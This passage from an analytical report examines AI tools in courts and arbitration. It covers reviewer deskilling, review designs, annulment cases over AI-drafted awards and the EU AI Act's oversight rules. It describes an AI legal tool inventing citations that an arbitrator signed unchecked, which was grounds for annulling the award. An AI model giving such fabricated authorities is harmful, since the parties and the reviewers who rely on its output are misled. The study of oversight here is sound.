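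People also keep a human reviewer so that somebody is answerable for the decision, and in many disputes the law requires one. Accountability is a good reason to have a person in charge, but it doesn't make the reviewer's overrides more accurate. An operator could ask reviewers to give a reason for each override and then check which kinds of reason tend to be right. Overrides explained by "the tool missed the second invoice" would probably be right more often than those explained by "the claimant seemed evasive." Where the law allows, a second person could check overrides based on impressions like the second before they take effect.

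### Loss of skill

The example assumes that the reviewer's skill won't decline, but it may. A judge who drafts a judgment has to connect each finding to the evidence, and sometimes discovers halfway through that the conclusion doesn't follow. If a tool writes every draft, she gets less of this practice. A new judge may never get it, though she will still have to notice when a draft's reasoning fails.

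Neither court trial measured whether judges lose skill by using AI. Mehmood and colleagues compared judgments from before and after the course, but didn't test how well judges worked once JudgeGPT was taken away. At about five prompts a week, the judges may not have used it enough to lose much skill anyway. Some uses, such as asking for criticism of a draft, could build skill, but only about 4% of requests were for criticism.

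The clearest warning about losing skill through reliance on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before they had the tool and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a shape on a screen is also unlike weighing evidence. But these doctors were experienced, so experience alone may not protect judges from losing skill either.

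A court could test for the same effect cheaply. Each month it could choose a few cases at random, have judges draft those without the tool, and ask other judges to mark the drafts without knowing who wrote them, treating falling marks as a warning. The exercise would also give judges back some of the practice they had lost, so that the court would still have people who could carry on if a supplier withdrew the tool.

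### Designing the review

One way to limit over-reliance is to have the reviewer record her own view before she sees the tool's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs that slow people down, using an online experiment about food choices. Taken together, the three designs made participants less likely to accept wrong advice than simply showing them the advice with an explanation did. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, so busy judges might look for ways around them.

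In a court, the method has two further drawbacks. The reviewer has to read the file before she can form a view, which uses up much of the time the tool was meant to save. Committing to a view may also make it harder for her to change her mind. The original study of evidence order, which researchers later repeated with GPT-4o, found that giving an interim view can affect people's final verdicts. An operator could limit the lost time by asking for a first view in only one case in ten. It could then record how often the tool changed the reviewer's mind and check whether the changes were for the better.

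The software could draft the best decision for each side instead of a single recommendation, so that the reviewer has to choose between them. This seems promising for contested questions, where one fluent draft can make a close case look easy, but neither court trial tried it. JudgeGPT's footnotes make checking quicker, but every judge with access had them, so the trial can't show whether the footnotes led judges to catch more errors.

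A court could also show the tool's advice only where it is likely to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues used their data to look for the best rule for doing this, and found that the judge should see the recommendation only when the risk scores were high. They estimated that this would reduce the rate of wrong decisions about new crimes by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation, which is a small gain. Nobody has tried the rule in a courtroom.

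Training has the strongest evidence of any of these measures, because the JudgeGPT trial tested it with working judges over many months. But that evidence covers only how much the judges used the tool and for what. To find out whether training makes judges better reviewers, a court could plant errors in practice files, such as a wrong date or a misquoted contract, and count how many the judges catch before and after the course. It could repeat the exercise with each new version of the tool, using the kinds of errors that version makes.

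## How courts judge whether a person made the decision

Planted errors could show how well judges review a tool's work in general, but someone who has lost a case wants to know whether a person decided that case. Courts have begun to hear challenges on this point, mostly about arbitration awards, and the challengers have had to rely on clues in the text of the awards.

### The rule against delegating the decision

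An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement, so an arbitrator who lets someone else decide gives the parties a decision they never agreed to accept. Lawyers express this with the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone who holds a delegated power can't pass it on. Under another maxim, "he who decides must hear", a party has had no real hearing if one person listens and another decides.

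A losing party can use this rule only if it fits a legal ground for annulment. US federal law lets a court annul an award if the arbitrators "exceeded their powers". The UNCITRAL Model Law, the United Nations' template for national arbitration statutes, has a similar ground, according to Pashaeva's *AI and Exceeding Power* (2025). It also allows annulment if the procedure differed from the one the parties agreed on. In England, the challenger must show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*.

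### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court's decision of 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) was the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning. The dispute concerned a missed deadline and a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults in care, signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident didn't arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted payment for the period in between. The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that autumn.

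Under a national agreement, Osman then had 90 days to give written notice of the disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, sent the notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years later. In July 2025, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument about the deadline. A month later he dismissed the claim as too late.

Jeanniot relied on a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The three judgments did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline, but that deadline came from the Labour Code, not from a contract, as Jeanniot had written.

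Osman and ARIHQ applied for annulment in early November, days before the three-month deadline. They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy, because article 2884 of Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on their own limitation periods and the legal period for a contract claim is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because a court can't annul an award for an error of law, even one about a rule of public policy, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. He added that the 90 days were a notice period, not a limitation period, and that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction case.

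Their second argument was that Jeanniot had not followed the arbitral procedure, which is a ground for annulment under article 646 of the Code of Civil Procedure. The health authority replied that the article doesn't mention AI. Sheehan agreed, but held that any serious breach of the agreed procedure can qualify, including one during the arbitrator's deliberations. The court must then consider the nature of the breach, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award.

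Sheehan gave several reasons why the chosen arbitrator has to write the decision. The parties selected that person for his experience and judgment. Writing the reasons can also reveal that a first impression was wrong. Article 644 requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, which rules out discussing the outcome with outsiders. Finally, people will stop using arbitration if they don't trust it.

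The health authority also argued that the court needed an expert to establish that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, was enough. The health authority cited cases in which courts had upheld immigration decisions made with software called Chinook, but the evidence there showed that an officer had decided and Chinook had only displayed the file. Here, every legal authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was false. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

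He annulled the award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and awarded costs. Osman has not won the money it sought, and the new arbitrator could dismiss the claim again over the same deadline. Neither Mayer Brown's account of the case nor Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* mentions an appeal.

### What the invented citations proved

Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, which Mayer Brown quotes. He said he had written the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he admitted he hadn't checked. If this is true, a person decided the case. Sheehan's own list of acceptable help includes assistance with citations.

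Jeanniot has an obvious interest in this account, and the award alone can't confirm or refute it. Still, the account shows the gap in the court's inference, because five false citations prove that nobody checked them but are weaker evidence about who chose the winner.

The finding that the breach probably affected the result is also open to doubt, because the genuine Court of Appeal decision on notice clauses tends to support the result Jeanniot reached. Sheehan reasoned that an arbitrator who had looked for the cases might have changed his mind. That is still plausible, since Jeanniot had treated the deadline as a "forfeiture" period, which only legislation can create under Quebec law, and another arbitrator had reportedly reached a different result on the same question. But the annulment is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the parties were entitled to reasons somebody had checked.

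Sheehan limited his ruling. An award might survive if it had a few wrong references, or if the arbitrator made little use of AI or used it on a minor point.

### LaPaglia v. Valve, and errors by judges

In the best-known American challenge, the evidence was weaker and the court never weighed it. A consumer, LaPaglia, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam. The arbitrator issued the award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*. LaPaglia's April 2025 petition alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

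The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces parts of both sides' arguments. LaPaglia pointed to statements in the award that no witness or document supported, such as a remark that the children's game Roblox had done well with horror elements. His lawyers' clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person wrote that paragraph of the award, and ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

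That answer is poor evidence because it was based only on the paragraph's style, and people in a hurry also write awkwardly and repeat themselves. The unsupported facts are more useful to a court, though an arbitrator can bring in outside information without software. Valve replied that the petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that didn't contain it.

On 9 December 2025 the federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. A challenger needs a separate basis for bringing the case in federal court, and the only one available had a $75,000 threshold, which the sum in dispute did not reach, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). The dismissal left the award in place, and the court did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether doing so would have mattered. The case history in Law360's *Lapaglia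 v. Valve Corporation* (2025) showed no later entries as of June 2026.

The same threshold would keep most challenges to small awards out of federal court, including challenges to awards in the American Arbitration Association's $25,000 construction cases. These would normally go to state courts, which could reach different answers. A US court that reached the merits might also be less receptive than Quebec's. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a single invented citation would be enough to annul an award.

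Judges make the same kind of mistake, as the two US federal judges who apologised in 2025 did, but the remedy is different. An appeal court can consider whether the judgment is right. Sheehan observed, without deciding the point, that a correct decision might therefore survive an appeal despite a procedural failing. This means that a correct award that cites invented cases could be set aside even where a court judgment with the same fault could stand.

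### Where assistance ends

Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may use clerks, researchers and translators, rely on the lawyers' notes, and consult colleagues. But they may not let someone else take over writing the reasons. Mayer Brown sums up the position as allowing AI to assist but not to drive the decision, a distinction that is hard to apply.

Three arbitrators might use an AI tool differently in the same dispute over a builder's invoice. The first reads the file, decides that the builder should win, writes her reasons, then uses the tool to find supporting cases and reads each one. The second also reads the file and decides, but has the tool write the reasons, which she then edits. The third starts with the tool's draft, finds it convincing, glances at two exhibits and signs.

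The first arbitrator is safe under the Quebec ruling, and the third has let the tool decide. The second is harder to judge because she chose the winner herself but skipped the writing that might have changed her mind. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) takes the strict view stated in its title. Wolters Kluwer reads the ruling more permissively and suggests that AI drafting would not by itself have led to the annulment of Jeanniot's award if he had verified the authorities. The judgment gives some support to both views, because Sheehan wrote that the arbitrator must draft the decision without delegating it, but also that using AI as a drafting tool doesn't always justify annulment.

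The parties' agreement can settle some of this. The ground that succeeded in Quebec was that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties agreed to. Parties who opt for the AI Arbitrator have agreed to a tool's draft, so using one does not in itself depart from the agreed procedure. They have also agreed to a human review, so an arbitrator who signed without reading the draft would breach that part of the agreement, even though the award might look the same.

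### When the citations are all genuine

Simson (2026) asks in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone would detect too much reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as hallucinated cases. Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer she interviewed, called the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly" because the arbitrator had fallen behind current practice in checking citations.

A better tool produces fewer false citations, which makes it harder to detect that an arbitrator hasn't reviewed a draft. Suppose an arbitrator signs drafts unread, and each draft cites five authorities. If the tool invents one citation in five, and the errors are independent, the chance that a draft contains at least one false citation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If an update cuts the rate to one in a hundred, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. A losing party who looks up every reference will then find no false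 citations in about 19 of 20 drafts, even though the arbitrator still reads none of them.

Other signs of AI drafting will also become less reliable. LaPaglia found it suspicious that the award took only fifteen days, but that speed will look normal if most arbitrators draft with AI. Newer models also write less clumsily, which makes their drafts harder to recognize.

An award with genuine citations is more likely to be right, but a tool can cite real cases and still misread an invoice. Even with a correct award, a party who chose an arbitrator for her thirty years in construction hasn't received what he agreed to if a tool made the decision. He would still struggle to win in court. He would have to prove the delegation and, under the Quebec and English tests, also show that it mattered to the result, and a better tool makes both harder.

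### Disclosure, logs and reasons as proof

One proposed substitute is disclosure. Under the American Arbitration Association's guidance, arbitrators should inform the parties when they use AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government. Law360's *Mitigating AI-based challenges in arbitration* (2026) reports that lawyers also recommend clauses on AI in the documents that set the ground rules for a case. Mayer Brown advises parties to agree on these rules at the start of each dispute instead of in the original contract, because the tools change quickly.

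Disclosure can protect the arbitrator too. In England, a party who takes part without objecting can lose the right to object later, so a party told in the first week that a tool will summarise the exhibits would probably have to object then. But a statement that the arbitrator "used AI in drafting" would be equally true of the second and third arbitrators in the invoice dispute, so the parties would learn very little from it about the arbitrator's review.

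Before signing the award, an arbitrator could also send the parties any authority they haven't cited. The lawyers could have looked up Jeanniot's five references in minutes. This step takes little effort and reveals only a small part of her thinking. It catches false citations, but it wouldn't reveal that she had never read the draft.

A log would be more informative. Mayer Brown recommends that arbitrators keep a clear record of how they used AI tools, both to protect themselves and to preserve the integrity of the proceedings. A useful record would include the version of the tool, the arbitrator's instructions to it, the successive drafts, and any view she wrote down before seeing its output. A dated draft from before Jeanniot opened the tool would have supported his account. A log showing that an arbitrator spent four minutes on a 30-page draft and opened no exhibits would be strong evidence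 that she did not make the decision herself. A log showing an exhibit open for an hour would be weaker evidence that she read it, since she may have been away from her desk.

The main legal objection is secrecy. A log may contain an arbitrator's doubts about a witness or a conclusion she later abandoned, and she may write less freely if the loser's lawyers can read it. But the Quebec courts explain the duty of secrecy as a way to ensure that an award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion, so using secrecy to hide a delegation would defeat that purpose. Typing the facts into an outside tool may itself breach the duty, as Sheehan warned, depending on whether the service keeps or shares what users enter.

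An institution could keep the log sealed and let a judge read it privately if the challenger first produced specific evidence, such as a false citation or a fact from outside the file. That protects honest arbitrators, but better tools again remove the clues a challenger would need. The institution would therefore also need to inspect a random sample of logs, even if nobody had complained.

Software can record a log almost for free, but arguing over the log is expensive. If each side's lawyer spends five hours on it at $300 an hour, the argument costs $3,000, which is more than the $2,500 a claimant pays for the entire AI Arbitrator procedure. Losing parties have a motive to start such arguments because they can't appeal on the merits. Law360 notes that even untested claims of AI ghostwriting can lead to further litigation. Quebec's requirement of a serious breach should stop some of these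 challenges, and courts could order anyone who brings a baseless one to pay the other side's costs.

A court can read the reasons in the award without raising the secrecy problem, because the parties receive them anyway. It could check whether the arbitrator answered the loser's best argument and explained why she preferred one document to another. Current models can write such passages on request, so this check is less useful than it might have been a few years ago for separating careful arbitrators from careless ones. References to something the tool never received, such as a witness's hesitation at a hearing, are better evidence. A documents-only case has no hearing, so the most useful proof there is probably a short note of the arbitrator's own view, dated before she opened the draft. Better drafting tools don't make that note less convincing, unless she had another tool write it.

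## Laws that reserve decisions for people, and the dispute over fixed lines

Courts apply the rule against delegation only after an award exists and somebody has challenged it. Legislators, court authorities and arbitration bodies have also written rules in advance about what a tool may do. Some are fixed lines, which reserve a step for a person however well a tool performs it. Others let the tool take the step but require its maker or user to take precautions, or allow a dissatisfied party to ask for human review.

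### What the EU AI Act covers

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts of a case, as well as systems used in similar ways in ADR. A court may use a high-risk system if it meets standards of accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

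The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take these words to cover tools that help with either task, so a tool that interprets the law can be high-risk even if it never recommends a result. The guidelines also classify tools that draft small-claims decisions or payment orders from templates as high-risk. The guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final version, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

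Germany's existing payment order software may fall outside the Act for a different reason. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act would cover a language model that did the same job.

A system's classification depends on the purpose for which its maker offers it. Human review doesn't change that purpose, so the Commission concludes that a maker can't avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human approval step, such as having someone click "approve" on every draft.

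The same test leaves out much of the software that shapes a case. It does not cover tools for parties and their lawyers, so it would not cover a European version of Garfield, even one that prepared most of the claims a court received. A court-appointed expert who uses AI to analyse evidence may be covered, but an expert hired by one side is not. A judge may type a case into a general chatbot whose maker never offered it for judicial work. The Act has provisions for people who put a system to a new high-risk use, but an authority can enforce them only if it knows what the judge is doing.

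An AI tool used in ADR is high-risk under the EU AI Act only if the outcome produces legal effects for the parties, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Clashing Frameworks*, an article on the Act and arbitration, notes that this matters most for arbitration, because other kinds of ADR often have no legal effects. If the American Arbitration Association offered its AI Arbitrator in the EU, the binding version would probably be high-risk and the advisory version might not be. Yet the tool would do the same analysis in both versions, and a party who couldn't afford to continue the dispute might follow the advice anyway.

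### The exceptions for preparatory work

Even within these areas, the Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, look for patterns in earlier decisions, or prepare for an assessment. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives examples that show how similar exempt and non-exempt systems can be.

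| What the tool does for a court | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Also recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, even if staff check it |
| Searches case law and summarises published decisions | Exempt |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not covered |
| Summarises the key arguments from the transcript | Possibly high-risk |
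| Lists facts in the file that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Exempt |
| Suggests how to resolve those facts | Probably high-risk |

In each pair, one extra function changes how the tool is treated, and a supplier could add that function in an update. If a court bought a tool for sorting claims, the next version might also generate comments on admissibility. The supplier couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the tool into modules, because the Commission assesses modules together if their joint output influences the decision.

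The Commission's treatment of timelines is less convincing. The Commission places a tool that reconstructs the order of events from the evidence outside the high-risk class, because it assumes the tool organises the material without evaluating it. But a language model that turns 300 messages into a timeline of 20 events has to select the events, and can leave out the one that matters. The Commission recognises this danger when a tool selects key arguments from a transcript, and it is hard to see why selecting key events should be different.

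### The duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

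Neither article expressly states that a judge must decide the case. Recital 61 states that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals help courts interpret an EU law and don't create duties on their own. The Act's binding provisions therefore impose duties of care, and whether a machine may ever give judgment depends largely on other law, including national constitutions.

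The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for this class of system to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reported. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Courts designing their oversight now therefore can't know which models they will have to oversee when the duties start.

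### Other European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule protects only individuals, so it would cover a freelancer with an unpaid invoice but not a limited company that owes the money. It allows exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, explicit consent, and decisions that legislation authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

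An operator might try to get around the word "solely" by adding a person who signs everything. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by requiring reviewers to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's automated score could itself be the decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a tool's draft that reviewers almost always sign.

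The EU's Digital Services Act separately gives users the right to complain when an online platform removes their content or suspends their account. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't make it by automated means alone. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary refund dispute between a buyer and a seller, but it does cover the suspension of a seller's account, which may cost the seller far more than any single refund.

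A 2025 directive on consumer ADR instead requires an ADR body that uses automated means to tell consumers in advance and to make review by a competent person from the same body possible, according to Conventus Law's *The New Alternative Dispute Resolution Framework*. Both parties have the right to a review, according to *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*, and the passage quoted by Il Sole 24 Ore shows that this right covers the outcome of the procedure. Member states must put the directive into national law by 20 March 2028 and apply those laws from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

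The directive thus allows a tool to decide first, provided that a person is available to review the decision afterwards. Like any system that relies on appeals, it does not help a consumer who never objects. It also leaves the review to someone from the organisation that chose the tool, who may be reluctant to find the tool at fault.

### How other courts and arbitration bodies draw the line

China has one of the clearest fixed lines. In an opinion of December 2022, its Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and remain responsible for the judgment. The rule doesn't depend on any fact about current tools, so improvements in them can't make it obsolete. It gives little guidance on how much of the reasoning a judge may accept from a tool.

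Brazil's National Council of Justice sorts court tools by risk in Resolution 615 of 2025. A tool that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. A tool that drafts supporting text for a judgment is low-risk, provided the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The European Commission would treat a tool that drafts a judgment's reasoning as high-risk no matter what the judge did. Brazil's approach fits the way careful judges work, but it assumes that judges actually supervise the tool.

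The guidance for judges in England and Wales, first published in December 2023 and since revised, mainly sets out a duty of care. Judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name and should check AI output before relying on it. The guidance has also advised against using AI for legal research and analysis, partly because public chatbots did not produce convincing legal reasoning. That advice depends on how well particular tools perform, so it needs frequent revision.

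The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted guidelines for online dispute resolution in December 2023. *Understanding the Impact of AI on the ADR Process* (Abbott and Elliott, 2024) reports that the guidelines call on operators to know the risks of their technology and to meet the latest standards of safety and fairness. This duty can become stricter as the standards change, without anyone rewriting the guidelines, although somebody still has to write the standards.

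In arbitration, the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate to AI. Under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, arbitrators should not give up their decision-making powers and are responsible for the whole award. Such guidelines are not legislation, though parties can adopt them. The AI Arbitrator analyzes a case before the human arbitrator does, and because the parties have agreed to that procedure, it is unclear how the guidelines would apply.

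A rule can require that a person perform a particular task, require that a party be able to obtain a particular outcome, or impose a duty of care. The type of rule affects what happens when the tools improve.

| Rule | What it fixes | What a more accurate tool would change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty of care for makers and users | Easier to meet the accuracy standard, but same risk class |
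| GDPR, Article 22 | Task: a person takes part in the decision, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act | Task: qualified staff supervise complaint decisions | Nothing |
| EU consumer ADR directive | Outcome: human review on request | Probably fewer requests |
| Chinese court opinion | Task: a judge decides | Nothing, as the opinion expressly states |
| Brazilian court resolution | Duty of care that depends on risk | Possibly a case for a lower risk class |
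| English judicial guidance | Duty of care | The advice against particular uses could change |
| Arbitration guidelines | Task: the arbitrator decides | Nothing |

### The case for fixed lines

One argument for fixed lines is accountability. Parties can question a judge's reasons and complain about her conduct, and in extreme cases the authorities can remove her. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, warns in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Future Social Ordering* that "robotic justice" could be as impersonal and frustrating as a website that doesn't work and has nobody accountable behind it.

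Fixed lines can also protect equal treatment. If people could give up a human decision for a lower price, large companies could put automated arbitration into their standard terms, and most customers would accept it without reading. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues for limits on this "contractual creep". A right that nobody can sign away would prevent a system in which only wealthy litigants get a judge instead of software. But the right helps only people who can afford to reach a judge. Someone with a $400 claim and no affordable procedure would get no decision at all, despite formally having the same right.

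The evidence on legitimacy is mixed. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them. The source of the data mattered much more to them than who or what made the decision. Human oversight removed the loss of legitimacy, but so did telling people about the automation. If notice works as well as human review, legitimacy alone is a weak reason to require review, although people who have just lost a case may feel differently.

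Cost pressure is probably the strongest reason for a fixed line. A court sees the savings from automation in its next budget, while wrong decisions harm scattered individuals who may never learn of the errors. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes the political appeal of legal services that promise similar or better quality, faster and at much lower cost. A rule that officials can't waive when money is short protects against that temptation. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) goes much further, claiming that AI, used as designed, will leave institutions rigid and without legitimacy. The Pakistani trial found no such collapse, but 40 weeks is too short to test a claim about slow decline.

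### The case against them

A fixed rule can stay in force after the facts that justified it have changed. The risk is greatest when the rule rests on a weakness of current tools, as the SRA's bar on case law does, and smaller when it describes the work being done. For example, the AI Act's wording about researching, interpreting and applying the law predates ChatGPT but still identifies the tools that matter. That wording was already in the Commission's original proposal, as a passage quoted in Verfassungsblog's *High Tech, Low Fidelity?* (2022) shows.

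Fixed lines can also encourage review in name only. If the law requires human review but the reviewer's effort is hard to measure, the easiest way to comply is to sign quickly. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable. The experiments on reviewers' habits support his first conclusion, though some reviewers do improve on a tool's output.

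Crootof points out that people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing it fail, but in a court each failure may harm a litigant. She warns that a person without that experience may become a figurehead, or a scapegoat when something goes wrong. The problem recurs each time the tool is updated.

Abbott and Elliott argue that accountability can be a reason to use AI tools instead of human arbitrators. An arbitrator will rarely admit to racial bias, and even a statistically significant pattern across her awards is unlikely to invalidate any one of them. An operator can test a tool for the same bias and reprogram or withdraw it. This advantage depends on someone running the tests and publishing the results, which the American Arbitration Association has not done for its AI Arbitrator. Crootof adds that trade secrets law can let companies withhold information that outsiders need to evaluate a tool.

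### Judging the decision by its quality

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh describes a contest between software and human judges that would replace fixed lines with a performance test. According to Crootof, software passes if it does at least as well as roughly ten average performers in the field.

This test has an advantage over a fixed line because it could be repeated for each new version of a tool. A version that did worse would lose its role, and people who need a cheap decision wouldn't have to wait for a legislature to act. But a general test can miss a rare and serious error, and it doesn't address objections unrelated to quality. Cox (2026) quotes Meg Leta Jones's view that treating a person in a wholly computational way reduces that person's dignity, an objection that would apply even if the decision were perfect.

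In 2019, Volokh also anticipated that legal values would change, and suggested replacing AI judges every three years. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the lead among models would change about 22 times between replacements.

### When law becomes part of the software

Crootof's main concern is what she calls technological-legal lock-in, in which law becomes harder to change once people build it into software. Judge-made law normally develops through small changes. One judge distinguishes an old case, another extends the exception, and eventually the rule is different. Judges also change their minds, and when they retire, people with different experiences replace them.

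Turning a rule into code interrupts this process. Programmers have to choose one version of the rule, and their choice can greatly change the outcome. In an experiment Crootof describes, programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. Programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets for a set of driving data, while those that followed its intent issued an average of 1.5. Even within the first group, the numbers varied widely.

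Once the software is in use, contracts, budgets and habits build up around it. The choices built into it are less visible than a statute, so people may forget that someone made them. A predictor trained on past cases will keep repeating old patterns until someone retrains it.

Keeping a judge involved may not prevent lock-in. Operators usually expect the judge to override the tool in exceptional cases, but when social attitudes change, the tool produces unfair results in ordinary cases. Crootof therefore calls for enforced updates, planned obsolescence and a dedicated budget for both. She accepts that lock-in can be useful, since a society may want to protect some rules from erosion, but she worries that companies seeking a profit will often choose those rules.

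### How tools may change what people value

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argue that the tools can also change people's idea of a good decision. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgment, from codified justice, which favours standard treatment. AI makes codified justice cheaper and makes it at least appear impartial. People get used to it, begin to see discretion as inconsistency, and then ask for more automation. Re and Solow-Niederman call this feedback "value updating", according to a review in Jotwell.

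In a contract dispute, for example, the law may require delivery within a "reasonable time", which depends on the goods and on what the parties knew. A 30-day limit is easier for an AI tool to apply. If most disputes go through such tools, businesses may come to prefer the 30-day limit and see a judge who considers a flood or an illness as unpredictable.

The reviewer in Jotwell finds a parallel in football, where referees now have help from video. Video generally settles whether the ball crossed the line, but it is only advisory on penalties and ejections. Even so, it may lead spectators to expect a correct answer where they once accepted the referee's sense of fairness. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, likewise argues that automation would probably change how people deal with the legal system, and that studies of outcomes can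 miss this change.

The argument is plausible but mostly a prediction. Testing it would require asking the same communities about fairness before and after years of contact with such tools. Codified justice existed long before AI, in sentencing guidelines and tables for disability benefits. Less discretion also isn't always a loss, since the federal judges who departed from the law in the car accident case showed little sign of acting out of compassion.

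### What frequent updates change

Both arguments date from 2019, when changing a legal tool usually meant rewriting code or retraining a predictor. Today's tools are easier to update, which reduces one kind of lock-in. If an appeal court changes the rule on agreements made by text message, adding that one judgment to the training data of a predictor built on 100,000 older decisions will barely change its predictions. An operator using a language model can instead add the judgment to the model's documents the same day and instruct the model to follow it.

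The link between AI and codified justice may also weaken. An operator can ask a language model to consider hardship or good faith without first turning them into a formula. But the model won't necessarily do this well, as Posner and Saran found with GPT-4o, and newer models need to be tested separately.

Frequent updates can also shift control over legal change to the companies that make the models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice on whether to break a contract when damages would cover the loss. If a supplier withdrew one of these models and a court switched to the other, thousands of parties could receive different advice even though no legislature or appeal court had changed the law. Suppliers now provide the planned obsolescence that Crootof wanted, but they decide when and why to withdraw a model.

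The speed and uniformity of the change matter too. Suppose 200 judges handle similar claims and ten retire each year. If every replacement takes a new view of a contested question, the share holding that view rises by five percentage points a year. Meanwhile, the judges issue conflicting judgments, and an appeal court can compare the two views and choose between them. If their courts all use one model, an update could change the result everywhere overnight, with no conflicting judgments to alert the appeal court.

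A court that has cut its staff, signed a long contract and stopped training judges to draft will find it hard to return to human decisions, however often it updates the software. In *High Tech, Low Fidelity?*, Diver and McBride describe another source of rigidity. If lawyers rely on the arguments a tool ranks highly, those arguments fill the case record, and later tools may rank them even higher. The AI Act's rule for judicial tools wouldn't address this because it doesn't cover software for lawyers.

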